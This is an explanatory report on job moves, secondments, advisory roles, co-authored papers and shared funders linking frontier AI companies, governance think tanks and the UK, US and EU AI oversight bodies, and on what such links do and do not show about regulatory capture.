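# Personnel moves and co-authorship between AI companies, governance think tanks and regulators

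## Which organisations are involved, and what counts as a link between them?

AI governance means setting rules for who tests AI systems, what their makers owe the public, and what governments can do when something goes wrong. Three groups of organisations do most of this work for the most capable general-purpose models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the models and write their own safety policies. Governance think tanks, which are non-profits or university centres, research what companies and governments should do. Government AI bodies test models, advise ministers or, in the European Union, enforce the law. People change jobs between these groups, hold posts in two of them at once and write papers together. Opinions differ on whether these links mainly give governments knowledge they would otherwise lack or mainly make governments more sympathetic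 to companies.

The personnel moves began because few people had technical knowledge of advanced models when governments started hiring in 2023, and many of those who did worked for the companies that built them. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, compared hiring at the new government bodies, counting from the day each announced its senior leadership. According to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the UK body had hired people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies by day 81. The US body had hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, by day 74. The EU's AI Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist after more than 104 days. CFG counted the quick hiring as a success, and it probably was for a body that has to test models. Critics have the same hires in mind when they speak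 of a revolving door, meaning movement in either direction between a public body and the industry it oversees. The shortage has continued, and in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the think tank's director, Ben Garfinkel, called expertise inside key institutions, especially government bodies, "uncomfortably scarce".

### Developers and think tanks

The developers have far more money and staff than the other two groups. Investors and paying customers fund OpenAI and Anthropic, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns and funds Google DeepMind. Each developer employs thousands of people, a small share of whom work on policy. A company's policy and safety staff usually contribute to its safety framework, a document in which the company sets thresholds of unacceptable risk and explains how it will keep its models below them.

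GovAI, which developed in Oxford and moved its UK office to London in 2025, advises on those frameworks. That year its full-time staff grew from about 30 to 40, and it spent $11.9 million, almost twice as much as the year before. The funders it names are Coefficient Giving (a large grant-maker, formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy; none is an AI company. GovAI studies the labour market, the design of regulation and biological risks from AI models, and it runs training programmes for people who want to enter the field. Its research team, which had 17 members at the last count, also answers requests for expert input from companies writing safety policies and governments writing public policy.

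The other think tanks differ in size, funding and focus. RAND is a general research institution with well over a thousand employees. It gets most of its income from US government contracts and studies AI alongside many other subjects, including defence and health. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* covers work ranging from AI chips to the ties between China's military and its civilian industry. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) studies export controls, international governance and AI agents, and it took on ten new staff in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research and consults for governments, academia and industry. Its core team grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. CSET, IAPS and LawAI depend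 mainly on philanthropic grants. All three are small, so a single departure or appointment can noticeably change the ties any one of them has to a company or ministry.

### The government bodies and their powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came first. Ministers founded it in November 2023, after the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, building on a taskforce that had been running since April. According to the OECD's entry in a database of national AI policies, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), it evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others before and after release. AISI advertises over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to top models. Taxpayers fund it, and CFG put the initial investment at over £100 million. In July 2026 the government broke up the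 science and technology department, where AISI began, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the new arrangement.

Until February 2025 the S in AISI stood for "Safety". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change to "Security" on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government was therefore seeking a commercial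 partnership with a company whose models its own institute tests.

The American counterpart has had three names. It started in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new version "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).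 By October the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US centre is small and unsettled. Its funding is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. That is less than GovAI spent in 2025, although the US centre can also work with the rest of NIST. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. In June the House Science Committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can reshape the centre largely as it likes.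 In October the White House was planning to take over three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information.

Neither the UK nor the US institute can license a model or fine the company that made it, and companies give them access by agreement. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* says the US centre's assignments from 2025 were to help industry develop voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. ABC News draws a contrast with car safety, where federal researchers crash the cars, publish the results and prescribe national standards. The UK and US institutes test models and sometimes publish what they find,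 although the US centre has stopped doing so, and they set no binding standards.

In CFG's comparison, the EU's AI Office is the only body with regulatory powers. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and started in 2024 with €46.5 million from existing budgets. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Suppliers of models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself, and fining suppliers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

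The UK and US institutes are therefore regulators only in a loose sense, which affects the argument about regulatory capture. Capture means that a regulator acts for the industry it oversees rather than for the public. At the AI Office, this could mean not imposing a fine or interpreting a rule generously. The institutes have a different weakness because they test with companies' consent, and a company that dislikes the findings could in principle withdraw access. In 2024, CFG raised a related worry that binding rules in the UK might damage the UK institute's good relations with companies, though it acknowledged that such rules could also stop companies from backing out of their promises.

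### Kinds of link

Researchers and journalists who say two of these organisations are linked may mean any of several things, some of which are much better evidence than others.

A job change is the easiest link to count because it has an origin, a destination and a date. For example, Allan Dafoe founded and once directed GovAI and now holds a senior governance post at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Team* page. Such a move shows that the new employer wanted the person's skills or contacts, but not whether the two organisations have had any dealings since.

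In a secondment, a person works temporarily for one organisation while still employed by another. In 2025, GovAI seconded staff to the UK's science and technology department. While it lasts, a secondment creates a closer link than a job change does, because the secondee works alongside officials and has a post outside government to return to.

A shared fellowship is a looser link. GovAI's three-month programme pays people to do a supervised research project, and graduates have gone on to AISI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two people who went through the same programme have training in common, but they may be friends or may have attended in different years and never met.

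Some people hold two posts at once. Jade Leung, a former OpenAI employee who helped to build AISI, became its vice-chair in autumn 2026 and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution alongside it (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Simultaneous posts show a current link between organisations, which a past job does not. The strength of that link depends on the posts. Of the 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows on GovAI's list, four work at Google DeepMind, but "affiliate" can cover anything from weekly collaboration to a courtesy title. Such lists can also be out of date. GovAI's still showed Leung in the two full-time government jobs that she was due to leave at the end of September.

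An advisory role shows that an institution asked for someone's views, but not that it followed them. LawAI reports that its director, Christoph Winter, served the EU AI Office in a legal advisory role on the code of practice.

Joint papers are the easiest link for network studies to use because the authors' names are public. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, from January 2025, has eight authors, including Alan Chan and Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who spoke at a GovAI event that November as a member of Anthropic's international policy staff. Whether the paper links GovAI to Anthropic can depend on whether the study uses authors' employers at the time of writing or later ones. Long author lists can also inflate the number of links. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, one of GovAI's 2025 publications, has 44 authors. Counting every pair of co-authors as linked produces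 946 links, though probably not all of those pairs corresponded about the paper.

A shared funder is the most indirect link. Coefficient Giving supports GovAI and, under its earlier name, provided the founding grant for CSET in 2019. This shows that one grant-maker judged both worth funding, and it may give both a reason to care what that grant-maker thinks. It does not show that the two think tanks have ever worked together.

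### Links and influence

None of these links is the same as influence. A shared paper shows that people worked together, not that any of them changed another's view. They may well have written it together because they already agreed.

GovAI reports that its researchers gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks in 2025, which establishes a link. Evidence of influence would have to include the draft, the comments and the final text, and show a change that the company would not have made anyway. Outsiders rarely see all three documents. Anderljung's role in the EU's code of practice comes closer to showing influence, because he was a vice-chair in the drafting and so worked on the text itself, but his contribution is hard to separate from that of the other people involved.

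A count of job moves also doesn't show whether a link weakens or strengthens oversight. A former OpenAI researcher at a government institute might go easy on old colleagues, or might know which test they would least like to face.

An organisation does not need any of these links to influence another. OpenAI, for example, has publicly asked policymakers to give the US testing centre more money and support, according to ABC News. Two former officials also told ABC News that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry. If that happened, a map of careers and co-authors might not show it.

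## Who has moved from AI companies and think tanks into government?

The clearest moves from frontier developers into government are at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff have led the research, but none of its three directors came from a frontier developer. In the United States, more of the senior officials discussed here came from universities and think tanks than from companies. The one head of the US centre known to have worked at Anthropic lost the job within days. The European Commission chose mainly academics and think-tank researchers to draft its code of practice, and the careers of the Commission's own AI staff are harder to trace.

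### United Kingdom

AISI began hiring while it was still a taskforce and announced its recruits in progress reports. In September 2023 it named an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and said it had recruited professors from Cambridge and Oxford. By the end of October it had hired leaders from OpenAI and from Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that organises tests of AI systems. By February 2024 it had added leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, along with 23 new researchers. The technical team passed 30 people that May and now has more than 100.

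It is not clear how many of the AISI team came from AI companies. When the team had just over 30 people, AISI said they included "senior alumni" of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It now uses the same phrase for a team three times the size. AISI gave no number or share either time, so the phrase does not show whether the share of company alumni has grown or shrunk.

Even the size of the whole institute is uncertain. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put it at roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, an announcement about a departing AISI strategist, describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years. The newspaper's figure probably covers only the technical staff. Calculating the share of company alumni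 would therefore require deciding whether to include the policy, operations and strategy teams. AISI says members of those teams have come from the prime minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and larger companies.

Jade Leung has worked at a think tank, at an AI company and in government. She helped to found GovAI and led its research and partnerships when it was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She joined OpenAI in 2021 as a governance and policy adviser, became governance lead, and moved to the British government in October 2023, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). AISI announced her as its chief technology officer in May 2024. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the official notice, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's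 AI adviser* (2025), she would split her time between Downing Street and AISI and report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary.

Leung's responsibilities as adviser were in tension. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages the building of data centres. She was therefore helping to direct the testing of companies' models while promoting investment in their industry. A career civil servant in the same two jobs would have faced the same tension, but Leung's years at OpenAI may have affected how she handled it. When she gave up both full-time jobs, for what the Cabinet Office called personal circumstances, she became security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce.

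Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before he joined the institute in April 2024. It was his first government job. He gave two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety progress was too slow compared with progress in AI, since every existing technical approach still had important conceptual or experimental problems. He also thought he could do more at AISI than on a company's safety team, because technical work close to policy had even fewer senior researchers than the rest of the field. All but one of the many people he consulted favoured AISI.

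Irving's account of his former employers was mixed. He wrote that most people at AI companies mean well but that market forces create "constant pressure to prioritise speed over caution". He had also felt uneasy doing safety research that might speed up AI development in general. Someone who leaves a company for those reasons seems unlikely to treat it leniently. But AISI published the essay in October 2024 partly to recruit people, and it ends by inviting readers to apply. The essay is good evidence of what Irving was willing to say in public, but it doesn't show why other AISI staff left AI companies to join the institute.

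AISI's recruits probably did not move for the money. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and according to The New York Times, many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some have never worked for a frontier developer. Xander Davies, who at 25 led the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, chose AISI over a tech job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an investor who had backed Anthropic early. He sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. The sale ended his financial interest in Anthropic, but he still knew the people who run it, which was presumably part of what made him useful.

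Oliver Ilott, AISI's first director, worked on Brexit and then on the pandemic as a civil servant, and was deputy principal private secretary to the prime minister before he took over the institute. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, shows that he was also once a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. In August 2025 he became the technology department's interim director general for AI. A year later he took charge of the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). AISI's former chief technology officer also has a role in the taskforce, which the government launched in July 2026 to put AI at the centre of its work, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

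Adam Beaumont replaced Ilott as interim director in autumn 2025. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and had worked in government since 2007. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* saw the choice as confirming the institute's focus on national security. His official biography, *Interim Director*, mentions managing partnerships between government and business but no job at a company. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he returned to GCHQ after less than a year.

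His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a political adviser and entrepreneur. He worked for Michael Gove when Gove was education secretary and was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, according to Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. He later co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers. As Rishi Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, he oversaw the creation of the institute he now runs. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, adds that he is a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, and has invested in over a hundred start-ups. It does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether any would gain or lose from AISI's work. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. He is a career civil servant who headed safety at the original taskforce, according to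 *Nate Burnikell*.

The institute has usually had company alumni in charge of the science and people from government or politics in charge of the organisation. Former company staff probably have limited power to steer it alone, because they do not control its budget or its relations with ministers, but the directors depend on them for technical judgements. The companies also had direct access to ministers. Sunak told The New York Times that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met him in Downing Street in 2023 and described how fast AI was advancing, and the idea for the institute came from that meeting.

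Organisations with less connection to AI safety have also placed people in the UK government. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* found that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had sent senior staff to work in the technology department, which was then in charge of AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute is the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy. The Ellison Institute is a research institute founded by Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, and his foundation is a major donor to Blair's institute. Faculty, a British company that sells AI services, had also placed someone in the department.

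In one of these postings, the Blair Institute hired a senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded that person straight back to the same job. The work may have changed very little, but the official now had an employer with its own views on AI policy. openDemocracy described this as a potential loophole in the rules on former officials lobbying old colleagues, which mostly concern people who leave government.

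Anyone who looked only at AISI to see where the government gets its AI expertise would find people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford, but would miss the organisations that seconded staff to AISI's parent department. The Blair Institute and Faculty have been more interested in getting the public sector to use AI than in catastrophic risks from it. Their secondees may have had at least as much opportunity to affect policy as AISI's researchers, because they worked in the department that wrote it.

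### United States

The American institute's first leaders came mostly from universities and government. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, with responsibility for evaluating models for national security risks. He had left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Cooper (2024), in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, listed four other appointments:

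- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, who directed the AI division of a research institute at the University of Southern California
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, from the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department
- Rob Reich, senior adviser, a political scientist at Stanford
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, who had been deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office

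The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on economic policy in the White House. None of the six came straight from a frontier developer, so a researcher who recorded only each person's previous employer would find no moves from companies to the institute. One who recorded whole careers would find at least one, Christiano's. This choice affects any count of personnel moves, especially when people spend a few years at a non-profit between a company and a government job.

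Kelly resigned after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, and Ilott replaced her as chair of the international network of AI institutes. The government renamed the US institute that June. Its new director, Collin Burns, held the post for only days in April 2026. The White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

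Burns lost the job because of experience at an AI company, whereas most worries about the revolving door are that such experience helps a person get a job overseeing the company and then makes them lenient. The removal may have had more to do with Anthropic than with AI companies in general, because the administration has been in open dispute with Anthropic. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected the company after an argument about the Pentagon's use of its models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Burns's removal does not show that the administration objects to industry experience in general, since Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, worked between Trump's two terms at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

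Chris Fall, who became director a week after the report about Burns, had spent most of his career in government. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, lists posts at the Office of Naval Research, the White House and the Energy Department, followed by three years at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies. Fall resigned in July 2026, and a department official said his appointment had always been interim. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, has been acting director since.

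| Institute | Head | In post | Earlier career |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | Oliver Ilott | 2023 to 2025 | Civil service; Institute for Government |
| UK | Adam Beaumont (interim) | 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ |
| UK | Henry de Zoete | From August 2026 | Political adviser; entrepreneur and investor |
| US | Elizabeth Kelly | 2024 to early 2025 | White House economic policy |
| US | Collin Burns | A few days in April 2026 | Anthropic |
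| US | Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Federal research agencies; MITRE |
| US | Arvind Raman (acting) | From July 2026 | Purdue University; NIST |

People other than the director have also reportedly helped run the American centre. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it around the time that Burns and then Fall took over, according to the report that CNA relayed. Under the plan to move three senior officials to the White House, all three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. If the report is right, Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive, has had a say in running the centre since spring 2026, although he has never been listed as its director.

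Jason Matheny made the best-documented move from a think tank into the US government. He was the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown University think tank, and had earlier led IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services. He held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022, then became chief executive of RAND. While at the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described the arrangement using records the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

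Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow people from state and local governments, universities and certain non-profits, but not from companies. The agency chooses someone, then signs an agreement with that person and their home employer on the duties, the length of the posting and how to divide the cost. The posting can last up to two years, with an extension of up to two more. The person can either take a temporary federal appointment and join the government's payroll, or work "on detail", in which case the home employer keeps paying salary and benefits and the agency reimburses all, part or none of the cost. Federal officials direct the person's work throughout, and most federal ethics rules apply.

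Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. If the repayments covered the full cost, taxpayers paid for his work and Georgetown did little more than process his pay, unlike in postings where a think tank or its donor bears the cost. His remaining link to Georgetown was that he had a job there to return to.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected to such postings in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He argued that AI fellows hired under the act might be shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He also claimed that large AI companies were using them to influence the administration from inside and keep out competitors. His letter named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune is the main source of money for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy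 supplied almost all of CSET's funding at the time. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration.

The Washington Examiner connected this money to export controls. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in a 2025 letter to keep such limits. The timing makes it doubtful that he was acting for Anthropic's benefit. The Biden administration introduced its main chip controls in October 2022, before Anthropic had released a product and more than two years before the letter. CSET researchers had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in 2019, before Anthropic existed. A more plausible concern is that a think tank's proposals entered government along with its staff. Whether that is a problem depends partly on whether people with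 other views had a similar chance to be heard.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had been on leave from his professorship, had followed the law and the ethics rules, and had taken orders only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same act to hire AI experts. The published documents give no reason to doubt his claim that he took no orders from outside government. That claim does not fully answer Cruz's complaint, because a funder who supports people with congenial views has no need to instruct them. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET did not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions, and that donors often back people who already agree with them.

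### European Union

Employees of the EU's AI Office work for the European Commission and can take part in enforcing the AI Act. Outside experts drafted the code of practice, but they kept their own jobs and could not take part in enforcement. The Commission decided whether to accept the code. Much more is known about these experts' careers than about those of the office's staff.

Lucilla Sioli, a career Commission official, became head of the AI Office in 2024. That spring the Commission also advertised for technology specialists on fixed-term contracts, some to work on AI safety. The EU's official directory lists managers' names and job titles but not their career histories, so it cannot show how many people in the safety unit came from companies or think tanks. LinkedIn could fill some of the gaps, but people write their own profiles and some officials say very little. Beaumont, for example,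 had almost no online presence when he took over AISI. A count based on LinkedIn would probably include more former company researchers than former intelligence officials simply because the researchers publish more about themselves.

The Commission named 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of the code's four working groups in September 2024. Nuria Oliver, who directs a research foundation in Alicante, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor in Frankfurt, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce them. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament based at Stanford, chaired the group on how companies should manage risk internally. One of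 her two vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, was a researcher at GovAI, a think tank that advises developers on their safety frameworks. As vice-chair, he helped write the EU's expectations for those frameworks.

Several of these experts also had links to the UK institute. Bengio sits on its advisory board and chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that AISI coordinated. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of Samwald's group, worked at the Oxford research group where de Zoete is now a visiting fellow. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair of Bengio's group and a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, had advised the UK's technology secretary and helped to set up AISI. By November 2025, four months after the code came out, he was working for Anthropic. These links would not appear in a list of AI Office employees, although those employees may rely on the code every day.

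None of the 13 worked for a frontier developer while drafting, and the Commission had asked for people without financial interests in the companies. Developers were among the nearly one thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society who could comment on the drafts, and the Commission held separate workshops for companies that supply models. The chairs probably had more influence over the final wording than most participants because they decided which comments to accept.

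The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and can send it a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. Members must be independent of every company that supplies AI systems or models. This rules out current employees of frontier developers, but does not by itself exclude former employees or people whose think tanks advise those developers.

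## Who has moved from government into AI companies and think tanks, and what rules apply?

Most of the officials known to have left government for a frontier developer worked in Washington, and most of them went to OpenAI or Anthropic. American, British and EU rules let nearly all such people take the job, but mainly limit whom they may contact afterwards and for how long.

Former officials bring different things to a company depending on their work in government. Someone who evaluated models knows how the government tests them and may know how rivals' models performed. Someone who drafted policy knows the reasons behind a rule and which objections officials took seriously. A former minister or army secretary may know much less about AI but can probably still reach people in government.

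### Evaluators

Elizabeth Kelly made the best-known move from a testing body to a company whose models it tested. As the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, she oversaw agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). NIST announced that the agreements also covered access after release and joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Kelly left the institute on 5 February 2025 and joined Anthropic in March, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

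Kelly probably took less technical knowledge with her than her old title suggests. She came to the institute from economic policy, and at Anthropic she heads Beneficial Deployments, where her job, according to her Concordia biography, is to make sure AI benefits humanity. But she did know how the institute negotiated with companies, including Anthropic's main rival.

Moves by the engineers who ran the tests are harder to track. Nitarshan Rajkumar went from the British government to Anthropic, but he had been an adviser rather than an evaluator. There is no similarly well-known move from the EU's AI Office to a frontier developer. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that such moves are rare, because companies seldom announce hiring engineers and governments publish little about junior staff who leave.

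### Policy drafters

Dean Ball worked at two think tanks, the White House and OpenAI within about 15 months. He was a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, until he joined the White House science office in spring 2025. He was the main author of the AI Action Plan, which set out the Trump administration's AI policy that July. He left in August for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank.

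Ball was due to start at OpenAI on 6 July 2026 as head of a new team called Strategic Futures. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* reported that he would answer to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The team covers catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, job disruption, and relations between frontier developers and governments. Ball said its task was to help OpenAI's leaders "shape frontier AI policy". He also kept a post at his think tank. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) listed him as a non-resident senior fellow there that August. His OpenAI job is therefore relevant to anyone reading his work for the think tank.

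Two more White House officials followed him into the industry that autumn. Sihao Huang, who had co-written a paper with GovAI researchers, led the science office's AI team and coordinated work on national security, science policy and semiconductors. He joined Anthropic in September as head of frontier compute strategy, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Thomas Lind handled AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as the director's head of policy and reported in June that he planned to leave. By early October he was working on cybersecurity and strategic risk in OpenAI's national security policy team.

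Huang and Lind may know something about testing as well as policy, because the heads of their offices, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, had reportedly helped to run the US testing centre since the spring. Huang's and Lind's published job descriptions don't show whether either man saw any of the centre's work.

Ben Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House from CSET as an adviser, later worked for Anthropic on safety and other issues. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* called him a key architect of the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation that would have limited exports of advanced chips to much of the world. While it was arguing to keep the chip controls, Anthropic gained someone who had worked on them in government.

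The largest count of departures comes from *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), published by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes giving senior government jobs to people with industry ties. The report identified more than 100 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine. OpenAI's hires include two people from the office that subsidised American chip factories and two former senior defence officials.

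This count is useful for finding names but of little use for judging how unusual the moves are. The group counts chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups and venture capital firms as part of the AI industry, so the total covers far more than frontier developers. One of Meta's nine manages a child safety project. The group also doesn't say how many senior Biden officials left government in total or how many joined banks and law firms. 财联社 counted at least two Trump officials at Anthropic and three at OpenAI during 2026, as of 9 October.

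### Politicians and senior officials

Dan Driscoll resigned as US Army secretary in 2026 after months of tension with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). OpenAI announced on 2 November that he would advise it on national security in a new post, with a focus on American allies. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Ex-Army Secretary for Cybersecurity Counsel* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says he resigned in September and was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance.

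Chris Liddell, deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. He had also been a senior executive at Microsoft and General Motors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). An Anthropic advisory council includes a former head of US nuclear security and a former senior Justice Department lawyer.

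In Britain, Rishi Sunak, who hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as prime minister, now advises Anthropic and Microsoft. His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, runs Anthropic's external affairs, and the former chancellor George Osborne has joined OpenAI, according to City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll*.

The time between leaving office and joining a company varies from a few weeks to most of a decade.

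| Person | Government post and when it ended | New employer | Approximate gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kelly | US AI Safety Institute, February 2025 | Anthropic | 1 month |
| Driscoll | US Army, September 2026 | OpenAI | 2 months |
| Ball | White House science office, August 2025 | OpenAI | 11 months |
| Sunak | Prime minister, July 2024 | Anthropic and Microsoft | 15 months |
| Liddell | White House, January 2021 | Anthropic (board) | 5 years |
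| Osborne | Treasury, July 2016 | OpenAI | 9 years |

Companies also hire intelligence officers, who may never have worked on AI policy. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Such recruits know how foreign spies work, which can help a company protect its models from theft.

### Why companies hire them and why they go

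In the article by 财联社, Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said companies know that the Trump administration can hurt or help them through government contracts, export controls and decisions about which suppliers are a security risk. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026. Nie Duncan said companies learned from the dispute the value of good relations with the White House.

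She said officials move because AI companies are becoming some of the world's most influential institutions, and those who want to shape AI governance can often have more influence inside one. She added that many people see joining OpenAI or Anthropic before their planned stock market listings as a chance to take part in something historic. They may also make a great deal of money. CNAS is itself linked to Anthropic, since its chief executive is a trustee of the trust that helps choose the company's directors.

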